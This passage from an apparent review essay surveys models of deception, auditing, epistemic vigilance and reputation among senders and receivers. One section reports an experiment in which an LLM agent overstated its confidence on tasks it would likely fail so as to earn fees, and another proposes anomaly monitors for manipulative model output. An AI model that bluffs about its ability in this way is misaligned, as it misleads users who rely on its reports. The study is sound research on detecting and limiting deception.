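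*Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) explains why sensible agents might reason this way. Nobody meets exactly the same situation twice, so people have to pool their experience across situations, and newcomers may have only summary statistics that someone else compiled. A pooled average gives most weight to the most common situations. If a seller makes 99 small sales honestly and cheats on one large sale, its overall lie rate is 1%, which is a poor guide to whether it will cheat on the next large sale.

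An earlier version of the theory, *Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005), includes an example about eye contact. Suppose half of all people are manipulative. Honest people like to look others in the eye, while manipulative people slightly dislike it and do it only when they have something to gain, which is in one encounter in ten. An observer who relies on average behavior concludes that someone looking them in the eye is honest with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.91. But when manipulative people have something to gain, everyone makes eye contact, so the probability is still 0.50.

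Ettinger and Jehiel connect this to what psychologists call the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character and underrate the situation. The receiver in their theory does model the sender's type, and the sender exploits that model.

Their other example shows that a half-informed receiver can do worse than one that makes no inferences. Two players play a zero-sum game twice. Fully rational players would randomise, and the first player would win 7.8 in total on average. The second player can limit its expected loss to 7.8 by randomising correctly, whatever the first player does.

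Ettinger and Jehiel instead suppose that the first player is equally likely to be a simple type that always makes the same move, or a clever type that makes it once and then switches. The second player knows only that the simple type always makes the move and the clever type makes it half the time on average. When the second player sees the move in round one, it therefore raises its probability that the first player is the simple type from 1/2 to 2/3. But both types open with that move, so seeing it should leave the probability at 1/2. The second player prepares for a repeat, and the clever type switches and wins 12 in total. The second player loses 10 on average across the two types, 2.2 more than if it had ignored its opponent's behaviour and randomised.

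### Senders that mind lying to different degrees

In Sobel's model, one lie exposes an enemy because friends never lie. The receiver's task is harder if senders differ in how much they dislike lying. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) studies a patient sender that suffers a psychological cost whenever it lies. Only the sender knows the size of this cost. The sender advises a long series of receivers, each of which appears once and sees all the sender's past claims and how they turned out.

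For example, suppose 30% of phones are good, and a buyer gains 1 from a good phone and loses 1 from a bad one. A reviewer gains 1 from every purchase and has a lying cost below 1, so it is always tempted to recommend a bad phone to a trusting buyer. If buyers know the lying cost exactly, Pei's result implies that the reviewer can earn at most 0.30 per phone, which is what it would earn by being completely honest. If buyers think the cost could be as high as 0.5, a reviewer with a lying cost of zero can earn up to about 0.49. If they think it could be 0.9, that limit rises to 0.58.

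As the highest possible cost approaches 1, the limit approaches 0.60. At that point the reviewer sells every good phone and an equal number of bad ones. Buyers then gain nothing on average by following its advice, whereas they would gain 0.30 per phone with an honest reviewer. These are the best outcomes a sender can get, and the same game has others that are better for buyers.

In the equilibria that Pei constructs, a sender can use up its reputation by lying and then rebuild it. While receivers are learning about the sender, every type lies sometimes, and the type most averse to lying does so least often. A lie therefore damages the sender's reputation but doesn't prove which type it is. If receivers forgive a lie because even a fairly scrupulous sender might have told it, they give an unscrupulous sender repeated chances to deceive them.

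Pei shows that dishonest senders can be worse off, rather than better hidden, when the sender might be a type whose conscience always outweighs its gain from lying. Mildly ethical senders can then earn more by imitating this very ethical type, which limits how often they are willing to lie. As a result, dishonest senders have less opportunity to lie while still passing for an ethical type.

### When failure could be bad luck

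A promise may fail because the sender is dishonest or lacks ability, and the receiver may be unsure about both. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this with a user who can do each task herself or pay an AI agent to attempt it. The agent knows its chance of success, reports either high or low confidence, and is paid whether or not it succeeds. Suppose a task is worth $100, the agent charges $10, and the user is certain to succeed if she does it herself, at a cost of $40 in effort. She should delegate only if the agent's chance of success exceeds 70%.

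An honest agent reports its true confidence, while a strategic one reports whatever brings in the most fees over two rounds. The user sees how well the agent does a task only if she delegates it. A strategic agent can therefore protect its reputation by admitting low confidence, because the user then does the task herself and never sees the agent fail.

Arghal and colleagues prove that complete honesty can't be an equilibrium. If the user believed every agent reported honestly, she would blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task without risking its reputation.

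How often the agent bluffs depends on how much the user trusts it. If its reputation would survive a failure, it claims high confidence on every task, however much it values the future. If it would lose the next job after one failure, it weighs the fee now against the chance of losing the next fee. On a hard task with a 15% chance of success, it bluffs every time only if it puts at least 46% of the total weight on the present. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks, and more often when the user trusts it more. Making such an agent even more patient changes how often the user forgives a failure but doesn't reduce its bluffing.

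Arghal and colleagues tested whether a real model behaves like this by putting an LLM in the agent's role and giving it its true chance of success on each task, so it couldn't have exaggerated out of ignorance. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, and hid its confidence on fewer than 2% of the easy ones. Where the theory predicts constant bluffing, it bluffed 72% of the time. It seems to have underestimated how readily its user would accept a high-confidence report, putting the chance at 68% on average when she was certain to accept.

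The exaggeration persisted on multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the LLM had to judge its own chances of being right. Outside the game, it reported 82% confidence on average and got 73% right, a gap of about 10 percentage points. The game's incentives raised this gap to 19 points. They also halved the difference in confidence between its correct and incorrect answers, from 0.285 to 0.139. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

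Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much two kinds of user would lose because of the measured behaviour. A naive user would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. A sophisticated user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed would still lose about 48%, because she could discount high-confidence reports but couldn't tell which of the high-confidence tasks were hard. The calculation uses one model's behaviour and a simulated user, so the percentages may not carry over to other agents. In general, though, awareness helps a receiver avoid acting on bad information but can't restore information that the sender has removed.

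A sophisticated user can do worse than a naive one if her starting beliefs are wrong. When every agent was strategic but more than 73% were highly able, the naive user did better because the sophisticated user turned down agents that would probably have succeeded.

### The audit game

A receiver can audit a claim to find out whether the sender lied. Suppose the sender gains *g* from an undetected lie and loses *F* if the receiver catches it. The receiver loses *c* by auditing and *L* by believing a lie, and an audit always reveals a lie. The receiver has to decide whether to audit before it knows whether the sender lied.

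Neither side can afford to be predictable. If the receiver always audited, the sender would never lie and the audits would be a waste. If the receiver never audited, the sender would always lie. In equilibrium, the receiver audits a share *A* of claims that leaves the sender indifferent about lying, and the sender lies at a rate *R* that leaves the receiver indifferent about auditing:

$$(1-A)\,g = A\,F, \quad\text{so}\quad A=\frac{g}{g+F}; \qquad\qquad c = R\,L, \quad\text{so}\quad R=\frac{c}{L}.$$

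With *g* = 4, *F* = 16, *c* = 1 and *L* = 10, the receiver audits 20% of claims and the sender lies in 10%. The receiver loses an average of 1 per claim, the same as if it audited everything.

Raising the penalty from 16 to 36 reduces auditing but leaves the lie rate unchanged. If the receiver kept auditing 20% of claims, nobody would lie. But auditing would then be pointless, so the receiver audits less until lying is worthwhile again, at an audit rate of 10%. The lie rate returns to 10%, because that is still the rate at which the receiver does equally well whether or not it audits.

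A receiver that can commit to an audit rate avoids this. If it announces that it will audit slightly more than 20% of claims at random, and the sender believes it, the sender's best response is never to lie. The receiver's expected loss then falls from 1 per claim to about 0.20. The harsher penalty now helps, because it halves the audit rate the receiver needs.

| Case | Audit rate | Lie rate without commitment | Cost per claim without commitment | Cost per claim with commitment |
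|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 20% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Penalty of 36 | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Audits at half the price | 20% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Gain from lying of 16 | 50% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Committing to audits is difficult because every audit of an honest sender comes back clean. The receiver would then want to stop checking, and a sender who expects that will start lying again. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) describes a solution in which a random device with known odds, like a roulette wheel, decides when to inspect. He proves that the inspector should inspect at the same rate as in the game without commitment, and that the other side then obeys the rules.

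His model also covers an inspector with a limited number of inspections. Suppose a receiver can audit only one of two claims, the penalty is four times the gain, and the sender plans a single lie. The receiver should audit the first claim with probability 1/6 and otherwise save the audit for the second, because the sender can lie safely once it has seen the only audit used.

Audits also have to catch enough lies to deter lying. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes a version of the game in which an inspection can miss a violation. If an audit in the original example caught only half of all lies, the receiver would have to audit 40% of claims to deter lying, and without commitment the lie rate would be 20%. If it caught fewer than one lie in five, the sender would lie even if the receiver audited every claim.

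The odd result about penalties depends on both sides calculating their best responses. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) instead simulates citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers, like the players in Vieira and Fontanari's coin-toss game. In a finite population, chance again eventually eliminates either crime or honesty among the citizens. Crime is more likely to disappear when the penalty is heavy, but also when it barely cancels the gain from crime, and is most likely to take over at penalties in between. If inspectors are very rare, the size of the penalty stops mattering. A harsher penalty may therefore reduce lying among agents that learn by imitation, but it can't reliably replace commitment.

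In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of *costly state verification*, a borrower knows how much its project earned, and a lender can find out only by paying for a check. The contract commits the lender in advance to checking certain reports. If the checks can't be random, the best contract resembles ordinary debt, in which the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender investigates only when the borrower reports that it can't pay. Random checks can be cheaper. In both cases, the lender pays to check the reports that a dishonest borrower would want to make. By the same logic, a buyer has no reason to test whether a phone is waterproof if the seller admits that it isn't.

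A good reputation can undermine audits. With the original numbers, a receiver that can't commit will audit only if it expects at least 10% of claims to be lies. Once it puts the probability that the sender is a friend above 0.90, it expects fewer lies than that even if every enemy lies, so it stops auditing and every enemy does lie. Relaxing scrutiny as a seller's rating rises has the same weakness. A receiver that can commit keeps auditing until that probability passes 0.98, because auditing at 0.20 per claim is worthwhile until the expected loss from trusting everyone falls below 0.20. But a receiver that has wrongly reached 0.999 after ten easy rounds would stop auditing under either policy. If the true probability is 0.50, it then loses an average of 5 per claim.

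## How a receiver can infer a sender's motive from what it says

A shopping agent will often meet a seller that has no track record and makes a claim that costs too much to audit. The claim may still be informative. If the agent can work out why different kinds of seller would make that claim, it can use it to draw inferences about the product and the seller's motive.

### The rational model of vigilance

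The most developed model of this reasoning builds on *Rational Speech Acts*, a framework that Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012 to explain how listeners understand more than a sentence literally says. The speaker imagines a *literal listener*, who goes only by what the words mean, and picks the sentence that would inform this listener best. A dog owner would say "my pet barks" rather than "my pet is a mammal", because many other animals are mammals. The actual listener knows that speakers choose this way and uses the sentence to infer what the speaker must know.

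The framework originally assumed that speakers want to help. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, dropped that assumption. Their speaker values each action *a* that the listener might take at

$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a),$$

where $R_L$ is what the action is worth to the listener, $R_S$ is what it is worth to the speaker, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. The speaker then chooses an utterance *u* with probability

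$$P_S(u) \propto \exp\Big\{\beta \sum_a R_{\text{joint}}(a)\,\pi(a \mid u)\Big\}.$$

Here π(*a* | *u*) is the chance that a literal listener takes action *a* after hearing *u*, and β measures how reliably the speaker picks the utterance that serves it best. Finally, a vigilant listener applies Bayes' rule as the phone buyer did, but uses this formula to calculate how likely the speaker would be to say *u* if the action were good for the listener, and how likely if it were bad. A listener that doesn't know the speaker's incentive or benevolence averages over the possibilities.

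For example, suppose someone recommends credit card X over card Y. One card is worth 1 to the listener and the other 0, with even odds on which is which. A literal listener takes whichever card the speaker recommends, β is 4, and the speaker earns a bonus *B* if the listener takes X. With only two possible recommendations, the speaker's choice follows the logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)):

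$$P(\text{recommend X} \mid \text{X better}) = \sigma\big(4[\lambda + (1-\lambda)B]\big), \qquad P(\text{recommend X} \mid \text{X worse}) = \sigma\big(4[(1-\lambda)B - \lambda]\big).$$

| Benevolence | Bonus | Recommends X if it is better | Recommends X if it is worse | Listener's belief that X is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 98% | 50% | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 97% | 3% | 0.97 |
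| 0.9 | 1 | 98% | 4% | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 98% | 96% | 0.51 |

Without a bonus, a speaker with benevolence 0.5 has no reason to recommend X except that X is better. The bonus gives it another reason, so the recommendation becomes weaker evidence and the receiver's belief that X is better drops from 0.88 to 0.66. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. Learning of one cause for an event makes other possible causes less likely. A speaker with benevolence 0.9 would rarely recommend the worse card for the bonus, so the bonus barely weakens its recommendation. A speaker with benevolence 0.1 recommends X almost regardless of its quality.

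The bonus worsens the speaker's advice most at the middle level of benevolence. The most selfish speaker gives poor advice even without the bonus, because it hardly cares which card the listener picks.

In all six rows the listener would still choose X, because its belief in X stays above 0.5. Discounting changes the decision only if the listener has other evidence. If bad reviews had already lowered its belief in X to 0.30, a recommendation from the speaker with benevolence 0.5 would raise it to 0.76 without a bonus. With a bonus, the recommendation would raise it only to 0.46, and the listener would choose Y.

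The listener can also infer the speaker's motive. Suppose it knows about the bonus of 1 but thinks the speaker's benevolence is equally likely to be 0.9 (the benevolent type) or 0.1 (the selfish type). If the speaker recommends X, the probability that it is benevolent falls from 0.50 to 0.34, because the selfish type recommends X nearly every time. If the listener then takes X and learns that it was the worse card, that probability falls to 0.04. If the speaker instead gives up the bonus and recommends Y, the probability rises to 0.94, and the listener should be 97% sure that Y is better. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) adds a similar speaker type, honest or deceptive, to a model of why people fall for misinformation.

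So far, the bonus has been unrelated to which card is better. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* extends the model to cases where the speaker's and listener's rewards are correlated. For example, an estate agent may earn a high commission on houses whose owners need to sell quickly, and those houses also sell at steep discounts. In the credit card example, suppose that the card with the bonus is the better one 90% of the time. Learning of the bonus then raises the listener's belief in X from 0.50 to 0.90 before the speaker recommends anything, and the recommendation raises it to 0.95. Without a bonus, it would reach only 0.88. With these numbers, a bonus leaves the listener more confident in X whenever the card that carries it is better more than 79% of the time.

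A listener that always judged a speaker less benevolent for having an incentive would draw the opposite of the correct conclusion in this case. People in the paper's experiments did not make this mistake. Wu and colleagues used the same model as the standard for judging language models.

### True statements chosen to mislead

The business school in the MBA example could mislead an employee with true data alone. In a simpler example from *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), an investigator funded by a drug company reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. An auditor would find nothing wrong with that statement because it is true.

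A receiver can protect itself by asking what else the sender could have said. Suppose a drug is equally likely to be good, helping 80% of patients, or bad, helping 20%. An investigator treats five patients but can describe only one, and describes a patient who improved. A credulous listener assumes that the investigator picked this patient at random, so its belief that the drug is good rises from 0.50 to 0.80. A vigilant listener assumes that the investigator would describe an improved patient if there was one. Nearly every trial of a good drug would include such a patient, but 67% of trials of a bad drug would too, so the vigilant listener's belief rises only to 0.60.

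The conclusion reverses if the investigator could have described all five patients. Someone promoting the drug would have mentioned every patient who improved, so the vigilant listener infers that only one did, and its belief falls to 0.02. The listener learns from what the sender left out, as with the phone makers that withheld their certificates.

Fang and colleagues found that, in their Bayesian model, vigilant listeners learn more slowly than credulous ones but recover the truth more accurately, even from speakers who only want to persuade. Credulous listeners learn quickly from cooperative speakers but are easy to persuade of falsehoods. In the drug example, a credulous listener needs four trials in a row that each report one improved patient before its belief that the drug is good passes 0.99, while a vigilant one needs twelve. But if the drug is bad and the company keeps running trials,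 the credulous listener will eventually become almost certain that it is good, because two in three trials still produce a success to report.

### Lies designed to be believed

A sender that is free to lie has to consider which lies the receiver will accept. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) models this as a game. The sender sees a true number and can report any number, and a larger number benefits the sender more if the receiver accepts it. The receiver can accept the report or call it a lie, and is penalised for a false accusation. It decides by considering how common each true number is and what the sender would report in each case.

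Suppose a seller tests ten phones, each with an even chance of passing, and reports how many passed. One seller in five is dishonest and reports a fixed target whenever the true number is lower. If the target is 8, then 81% of reports of 8 are false, because eight passes are rare. The share falls to 59% for a target of 7 and 38% for a target of 6. A buyer that questions any report more likely to be false than true would therefore question an 8 or a 7 but accept a 6, so a dishonest seller that understands this will claim 6.

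If the buyer doesn't challenge reports of 6, more sellers have a reason to make them. If all sellers did so, 75% of reports of 6 would be false, and the buyer should start challenging those too. Sellers would then switch to another lie, and the two sides could keep adjusting to each other forever.

Oey and colleagues break the cycle by assuming that people differ in how many steps they think ahead. A zero-step receiver challenges reports at random, a one-step receiver assumes that the sender expects random challenges, and so on. Each player treats its opponent as a weighted mix of these depths and chooses its best response to that mix. Participants fitted their lies to what the audience believed, even when they knew those beliefs were wrong. This counts against a rival theory that people limit their lies to protect their self-image, since the audience's beliefs shouldn't matter under that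 theory. The model's weak point is its weights, which researchers usually tune to match how people behave in the game, without separately measuring how deeply real opponents think.

### Senders that think one level deeper

The vigilant listener in the credit card example assumes that the speaker expects a literal listener. A speaker that knows its listener is vigilant can exploit this assumption.

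*The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (Conradie, Manoorkar et al., 2026) analyses the problem using a rule that the historian Baruch Halpern applies to ancient royal propaganda. The annals of the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser exaggerate real events, so Halpern asks what is the least the king could have done to support each claim. A king who says he conquered Egypt may have only raided a border station in the Sinai. In the formal version, the listener knows which claims the speaker would make after each possible event. When the speaker makes a claim, the listener lists every event that could have led to it. The list always includes the true event if the speaker exaggerates in the way the listener expects.

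A king who knows that readers will discount his claims can make a larger claim, so that it still looks like a conquest after they discount it. Conradie and colleagues show that a speaker at this level picks the claim that leaves the listener with the most favourable list. If the listener realises this too, it usually learns nothing, because the speaker would make the same claim whatever had happened. They compare the speaker to a stage magician who distracts the audience from the real trick by letting it think it has spotted how he cheats.

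A receiver that listens to two rivals can still be deceived. The economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein showed that a listener can tell which of two disputants is honest if it knows how each would lie and if, whenever one would report B when the truth is A, the other would not report A when the truth is B. But Conradie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on what each side can claim, a disputant that knows how its rival will lie can win whatever the truth is.

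*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates similar exploitation in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money, in multiples of 0.1. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

The receiver believes it faces one of two simple kinds of sender. A responsive sender starts with a low offer and raises it after each rejection, up to a limit, while a random sender offers any amount with equal probability. Rejecting a responsive sender's low offers is worthwhile because it leads to better ones. Rejecting a random sender's offers doesn't influence what it offers next, so the receiver accepts whatever it gets.

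A sender that can simulate this receiver opens with a generous offer, which a responsive sender would almost never make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random and keeps accepting offers even after they drop sharply. It applies Bayes' rule correctly throughout, but a random sender is as likely to make a run of stingy offers as any other particular sequence, so the run does not seem unusual to the receiver. On average, the sender kept 40 to 70% more than the receiver expected.

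### Receivers that see strategy where there is none

A receiver can reason too deeply about a sender's motives. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a friend who doesn't return your wave. The simplest explanation is that the friend didn't see you. If you reason further about the friend's mind, you might conclude that the friend saw you and chose to ignore you, or even followed you to that street to upset you.

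The paper develops an idea from *Between prudence and paranoia*, a 2023 workshop paper by Alon, Schulz and colleagues. In the simulations, deep reasoning protected receivers against strategic senders. But receivers that reasoned too deeply about a simple, sincere sender came to believe it was trying to trick them, overreacted and lost money. This happened only if they believed that the sender's actions were intentional. Alon and colleagues suggest that paranoia may therefore come from too much strategic reasoning rather than a poor theory of mind. The simulations show that this is possible, but not that it happens in patients.

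These agents make this error because each assumes that its partner reasons exactly one level less deeply than it does, and so cannot represent a much simpler partner. The model by Oey and colleagues avoids the error by using a mix of reasoning depths, which always assigns some probability to simple opponents.

Mistaken suspicion is harmful in the credit card example too. If a friend has benevolence 0.5 and no bonus, but the listener wrongly suspects benevolence 0.1 and a secret bonus, the listener will believe the friend's advice with probability 0.51 instead of 0.88 and lose nearly all the information in it. People may be prone to related mistakes. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, asked people to guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues, and reported limits in how they reasoned about both random and deliberately misleading clues.

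### Noticing a sender that one cannot model

Alon and colleagues argue that a receiver can't always avoid manipulation by modelling a sender that reasons more deeply than it does. The sender's plan includes a full simulation of the receiver, so the receiver would have to model itself from the outside, which leads to paradoxes of self-reference. Their proposal, *ℵ-IPOMDP* ("aleph-IPOMDP"), lets a receiver notice that something is wrong without understanding what. IPOMDP stands for interactive partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework for agents that model one another. They compare the idea to guard ants that can't see through a parasite's disguise but could notice that it is feasting while the other ants work.

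A receiver can use Bayes' rule to rank the explanations it already has, but not to tell whether any of them is good enough. ℵ-IPOMDP adds two checks for this. The receiver simulates many games with each kind of sender it knows and compares them with what it has seen.

The receiver can also check the pattern of offers by compressing the observed and simulated sequences with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, so a supposedly random sender that keeps making the same low offer stands out. In games where a sender's moves don't depend on earlier ones, the receiver only needs to compare how often each move occurs.

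The other check uses total earnings. Twelve random offers add up to 6 units on average and to less than 4 only about 3% of the time. If a sender's offers average 0.2, they total 2.4, which a random sender is very unlikely to produce, even though each particular sequence of offers is as likely as any other.

If a known type of sender fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once the receiver has ruled out every type, it stops relying on its beliefs about the sender and switches to a defensive policy, which in the ultimatum game means rejecting all further offers. This hurts both players, but a sender that can simulate the receiver will foresee the rejections and has a reason to avoid triggering them.

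In the simulations, deceptive senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and give away more. With one pair of settings for the two checks, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%, but a smaller ratio doesn't necessarily leave the receiver better off. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings. Against a deceptive sender willing to accept a small share, some left the receiver's earnings roughly unchanged and others cut them by more than half. A sender that insisted on keeping at least half the money mostly declined to deal.

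Under strict settings, the checks also led the receiver to mistake senders that really were random for deceivers and reject offers it should have accepted. No combination worked best against every kind of sender. A deceiver that knows the settings can also calculate how much it can deceive the receiver without being detected, although staying within that limit reduces its gains.

Alon and colleagues also tested the method in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. One of two payoff tables applies, and only the row player knows which. A simple column player tries to infer the table from the row player's moves. A row player that reasons one level deeper acts as though the other table applied, so the column player chooses the wrong columns and loses 4 points a round. A column player that reasons even more deeply recognizes the bluff and exploits it to win 2 points a round.

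When the researchers gave the bluffing row player the anomaly check, it noticed that the column player's moves didn't fit its expectations. It switched to the move with the best worst-case result, which in this game meant playing honestly. Both players then scored zero. Only the check on patterns of moves could help, because the players couldn't see the payoffs until the end of the game.

All of these players were simulated, and they knew the rules and possible payoffs of their games. Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar monitor could check a language model's output for manipulation, but a receiver would first need a good model of normal output in each context.

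A later paper, *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024), argues that an agent must decide whether a situation calls for theory of mind, and how deeply to reason, before it considers what anyone believes. An anomaly check could help with that decision by showing when the current depth isn't enough. Alon and colleagues mention deeper reasoning as an alternative to rejecting every offer, but warn that it could start a computationally demanding arms race.

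## The reputation game: naive, critical and smart receivers in simulation

A receiver in a group can ask others what they think of a sender, although they may lie too. Enßlin and colleagues simulated this situation in their *reputation game*, in which agents talk only about how honest each of them is. They built five types of receiver. The simplest believes everything, and the most advanced compares each message with what the speaker seems to believe and want.

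### The rules of the game

Each agent has a fixed honesty, which is the share of its statements that are honest. In every round, each agent starts one conversation by picking a partner and a subject, which can be a third agent or either of the two talking. Each then tells the other how honest the subject supposedly is. Agents want a high reputation because listeners give more weight to speakers they consider honest. Agents can't check claims and never learn one another's true honesty.

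An agent stores its opinion of another agent as two counts, μ for honest statements and λ for lies. The counts define a *Beta distribution*, a curve used in many models of reputation, which shows how plausible each level of honesty between 0 and 1 is. The average of this curve is the other agent's reputation with the listener:

$$r = \frac{\mu+1}{\mu+\lambda+2}$$

Without any evidence, both counts are 0 and *r* is 0.5. Counts of 50 and 50 also give 0.5, but the curve is much narrower and takes more evidence to shift.

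An honest speaker shares its own counts of the subject's honest statements and lies. A liar starts from what it thinks the listener already believes, then adds to the honest count if the subject is itself or a friend, and to the lie count if the subject is an enemy. A friend is an agent that last spoke better of the liar than the others typically did. Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022), in *Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective*, report that liars in an early version distorted their own beliefs instead. This failed badly because such lies surprised listeners more than honest statements did.

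Listeners have two certain signs of whether a speaker is being honest. Most liars "blush" in 10% of their lies, which gives the lie away. A speaker can also make a *confession* by rating itself below the listener's current opinion of it. The listener then infers from motive that the speaker is being honest, because a liar would have made itself look better.

The agents have no comparable way to judge competence. They assume that any honest speaker is well informed, so an honest agent that believes a false rumour passes it on as effectively as it would a fact.

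### How each receiver handles one message

Suppose a listener has credited a speaker with 7 honest statements and 5 lies, which gives a reputation of 0.57. The speaker has never talked to it about itself before. It now claims a record of 23 honest statements and 1 lie, or a rating of 0.92, and doesn't blush. The listener first estimates the probability *y* that the message is honest. Bayes' rule gives

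$$y = \frac{1}{1 + R\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)},$$

where *R* is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the speaker were lying than if it were honest. The receiver types differ in the evidence they use to calculate *R*.

A naive receiver sets *R* to 0, so *y* is 1.

An *uncritical* receiver considers the speaker's reputation, blushes and confessions. Honest speakers never blush and liars blush 10% of the time, so the absence of a blush gives an *R* of 0.9 and a *y* of 0.60. (In the paper's main text, uncritical receivers use confessions, but in an appendix only more advanced types do.) A *deaf* receiver also uses reputation and blushes. It ignores the content of messages but can still learn about the speakers.

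A *critical* receiver also asks how surprising the message is. It measures the surprise *s* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and compares it with a personal scale κ that starts at 1. With no blush or confession,

$$R = 0.9 \times \frac{(s/\kappa)^2}{2}.$$

A surprise above about 1.4κ counts against the message, and a smaller one counts in its favour. In the example, *s* is 7.1, so *R* is 22.8 and *y* falls to 0.06.

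A *smart* receiver adds one more test, which compares the message with two records. The first, drawn mainly from messages it found credible, holds what the speaker seems to believe. The second, drawn mainly from messages it doubted, holds what the speaker seems to want it to believe. All the agents keep these records, but only smart ones use them to detect lies. A new lie should resemble the second record, because each lie is a shifted copy of what the speaker thinks the listener believes. If the message is 3κ from the first record and 1κ from the second, the receiver multiplies *R* by $e^{3-1}$, or about 7.4, which would lower *y* from 0.06 to 0.01. With the distances reversed, *y* would rise to 0.30. At a first meeting the records are empty, so a smart receiver gives the same answer as a critical one.

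Next, the listener updates its opinion of the speaker. If the message is honest, the listener should add the 23 honest statements and 1 lie that the speaker reported, plus 1 honest statement for the message itself. Its counts become 31 and 6, for a reputation of 0.82. If the message is a lie, it should ignore the content and record 1 more lie. Its counts become 7 and 6, for a reputation of 0.53. The correct belief mixes the two outcomes:

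$$P(x) = y\,P(x \mid 31, 6) + (1-y)\,P(x \mid 7, 6)$$

The agent can store only one pair of counts, so it replaces this mixture with the Beta distribution that loses the least information. Mathematically, this is the one that leaves the averages of ln *x* and ln(1 − *x*) unchanged. The formulas give these results:

| Receiver | Probability that the message is honest | New counts | New reputation |
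|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 31 and 6 | 0.82 |
| Uncritical | 0.60 | 4.1 and 1.2 | 0.70 |
| Critical | 0.06 | 5.4 and 4.2 | 0.55 |

The uncritical receiver started with 12 statements' worth of evidence, heard a claim worth 24 more, and ended with 5.3, because the two possible outcomes lie far apart and only a broad curve can cover both.

The loss is worse when a message contradicts a firm opinion. Enßlin and colleagues describe a listener that has counts of 1 and 23 and is almost certain that the speaker is a liar. It gives the same boast only an 8% chance of being honest, but its counts still fall to 0 and 6.8, so a message it considers almost certainly false erases most of its evidence. *Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective* explains that the agents can't remove a message from their beliefs after discovering that its source was deceptive, because they don't store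 which opinions depended on which speakers.

### Three agents in conversation

To compare the receivers, Enßlin and colleagues simulated 300 rounds of conversation among three agents with honesties of 0.97, 0.80 and 0.27. They reused the same random numbers for each receiver type, so the same agents talked and lied at the same moments. But they showed only one run per type, and in this game small changes can lead to very different histories, so the runs illustrate how the receivers work but don't measure how well they perform.

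Deaf agents quickly learned their own honesty by observing themselves. They learned about each other slowly, from occasional blushes, but got the tendencies right. Uncritical agents pooled what they knew and formed much more accurate opinions. However, they underestimated the 0.80 agent's honesty and were too sure of their estimate. Even that agent adopted the estimate, although it could count its own lies. The agents couldn't tell when an opinion they heard repeated something they had said earlier, so they counted it as new evidence.

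Critical agents ended up with opinions similar to those of uncritical agents but took longer to accept a true warning. In the uncritical run, the liar confessed twice to the 0.80 agent, which then repeatedly told the most honest agent that the liar was dishonest. The most honest agent came to agree after about 150 messages. In the critical run, this took 291 messages because the warnings contradicted its beliefs and therefore looked suspicious.

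In a fourth run, Enßlin and colleagues made only the liar smart. Its better picture of the others' beliefs helped it both detect lies and design lies that they would accept, and its lies held down the reputation of the 0.80 agent. The run therefore can't show how much a smart receiver gains from better lie detection alone.

### Propaganda

A separate experiment tested the receivers against one persistent liar, a propagandist that never blushed. All the other agents were completely honest, so a smart receiver's skill at lying could not affect the result. For 75 rounds, the propagandist told three receivers that it had made 1,000 honest statements and no lies, equivalent to a rating of 0.999. Its initial reputation was 0.2 with a sceptical receiver, 0.5 with a neutral one and 0.8 with a trusting one.

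Uncritical receivers all quickly came to see the propagandist as highly honest. Their ratings of its honesty stayed somewhat below 0.999 because the agents try to count only what the speaker has not told them before. A naive receiver would have accepted the whole claim the first time.

Critical receivers resisted the propagandist at first. The sceptic and the neutral receiver even lowered their opinion of it because they took each boast as another lie. But after five rounds their opinion began to rise, and the sceptic's rose the most.

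The cause was the scale κ. A receiver has to learn what counts as a surprising message in its group, so it sets κ to the median of its last ten surprises, divided by √π. After five boasts, half of the ten entries were propaganda and the median began to climb. The paper's formulas show how large the effect could be:

| Receiver | Surprise of the first boast | Initial probability that it is honest | κ if the boasts fill most of the list |
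|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 27.0 | 0.1% | 15.2 |
| Neutral | 5.9 | 6% | 3.3 |
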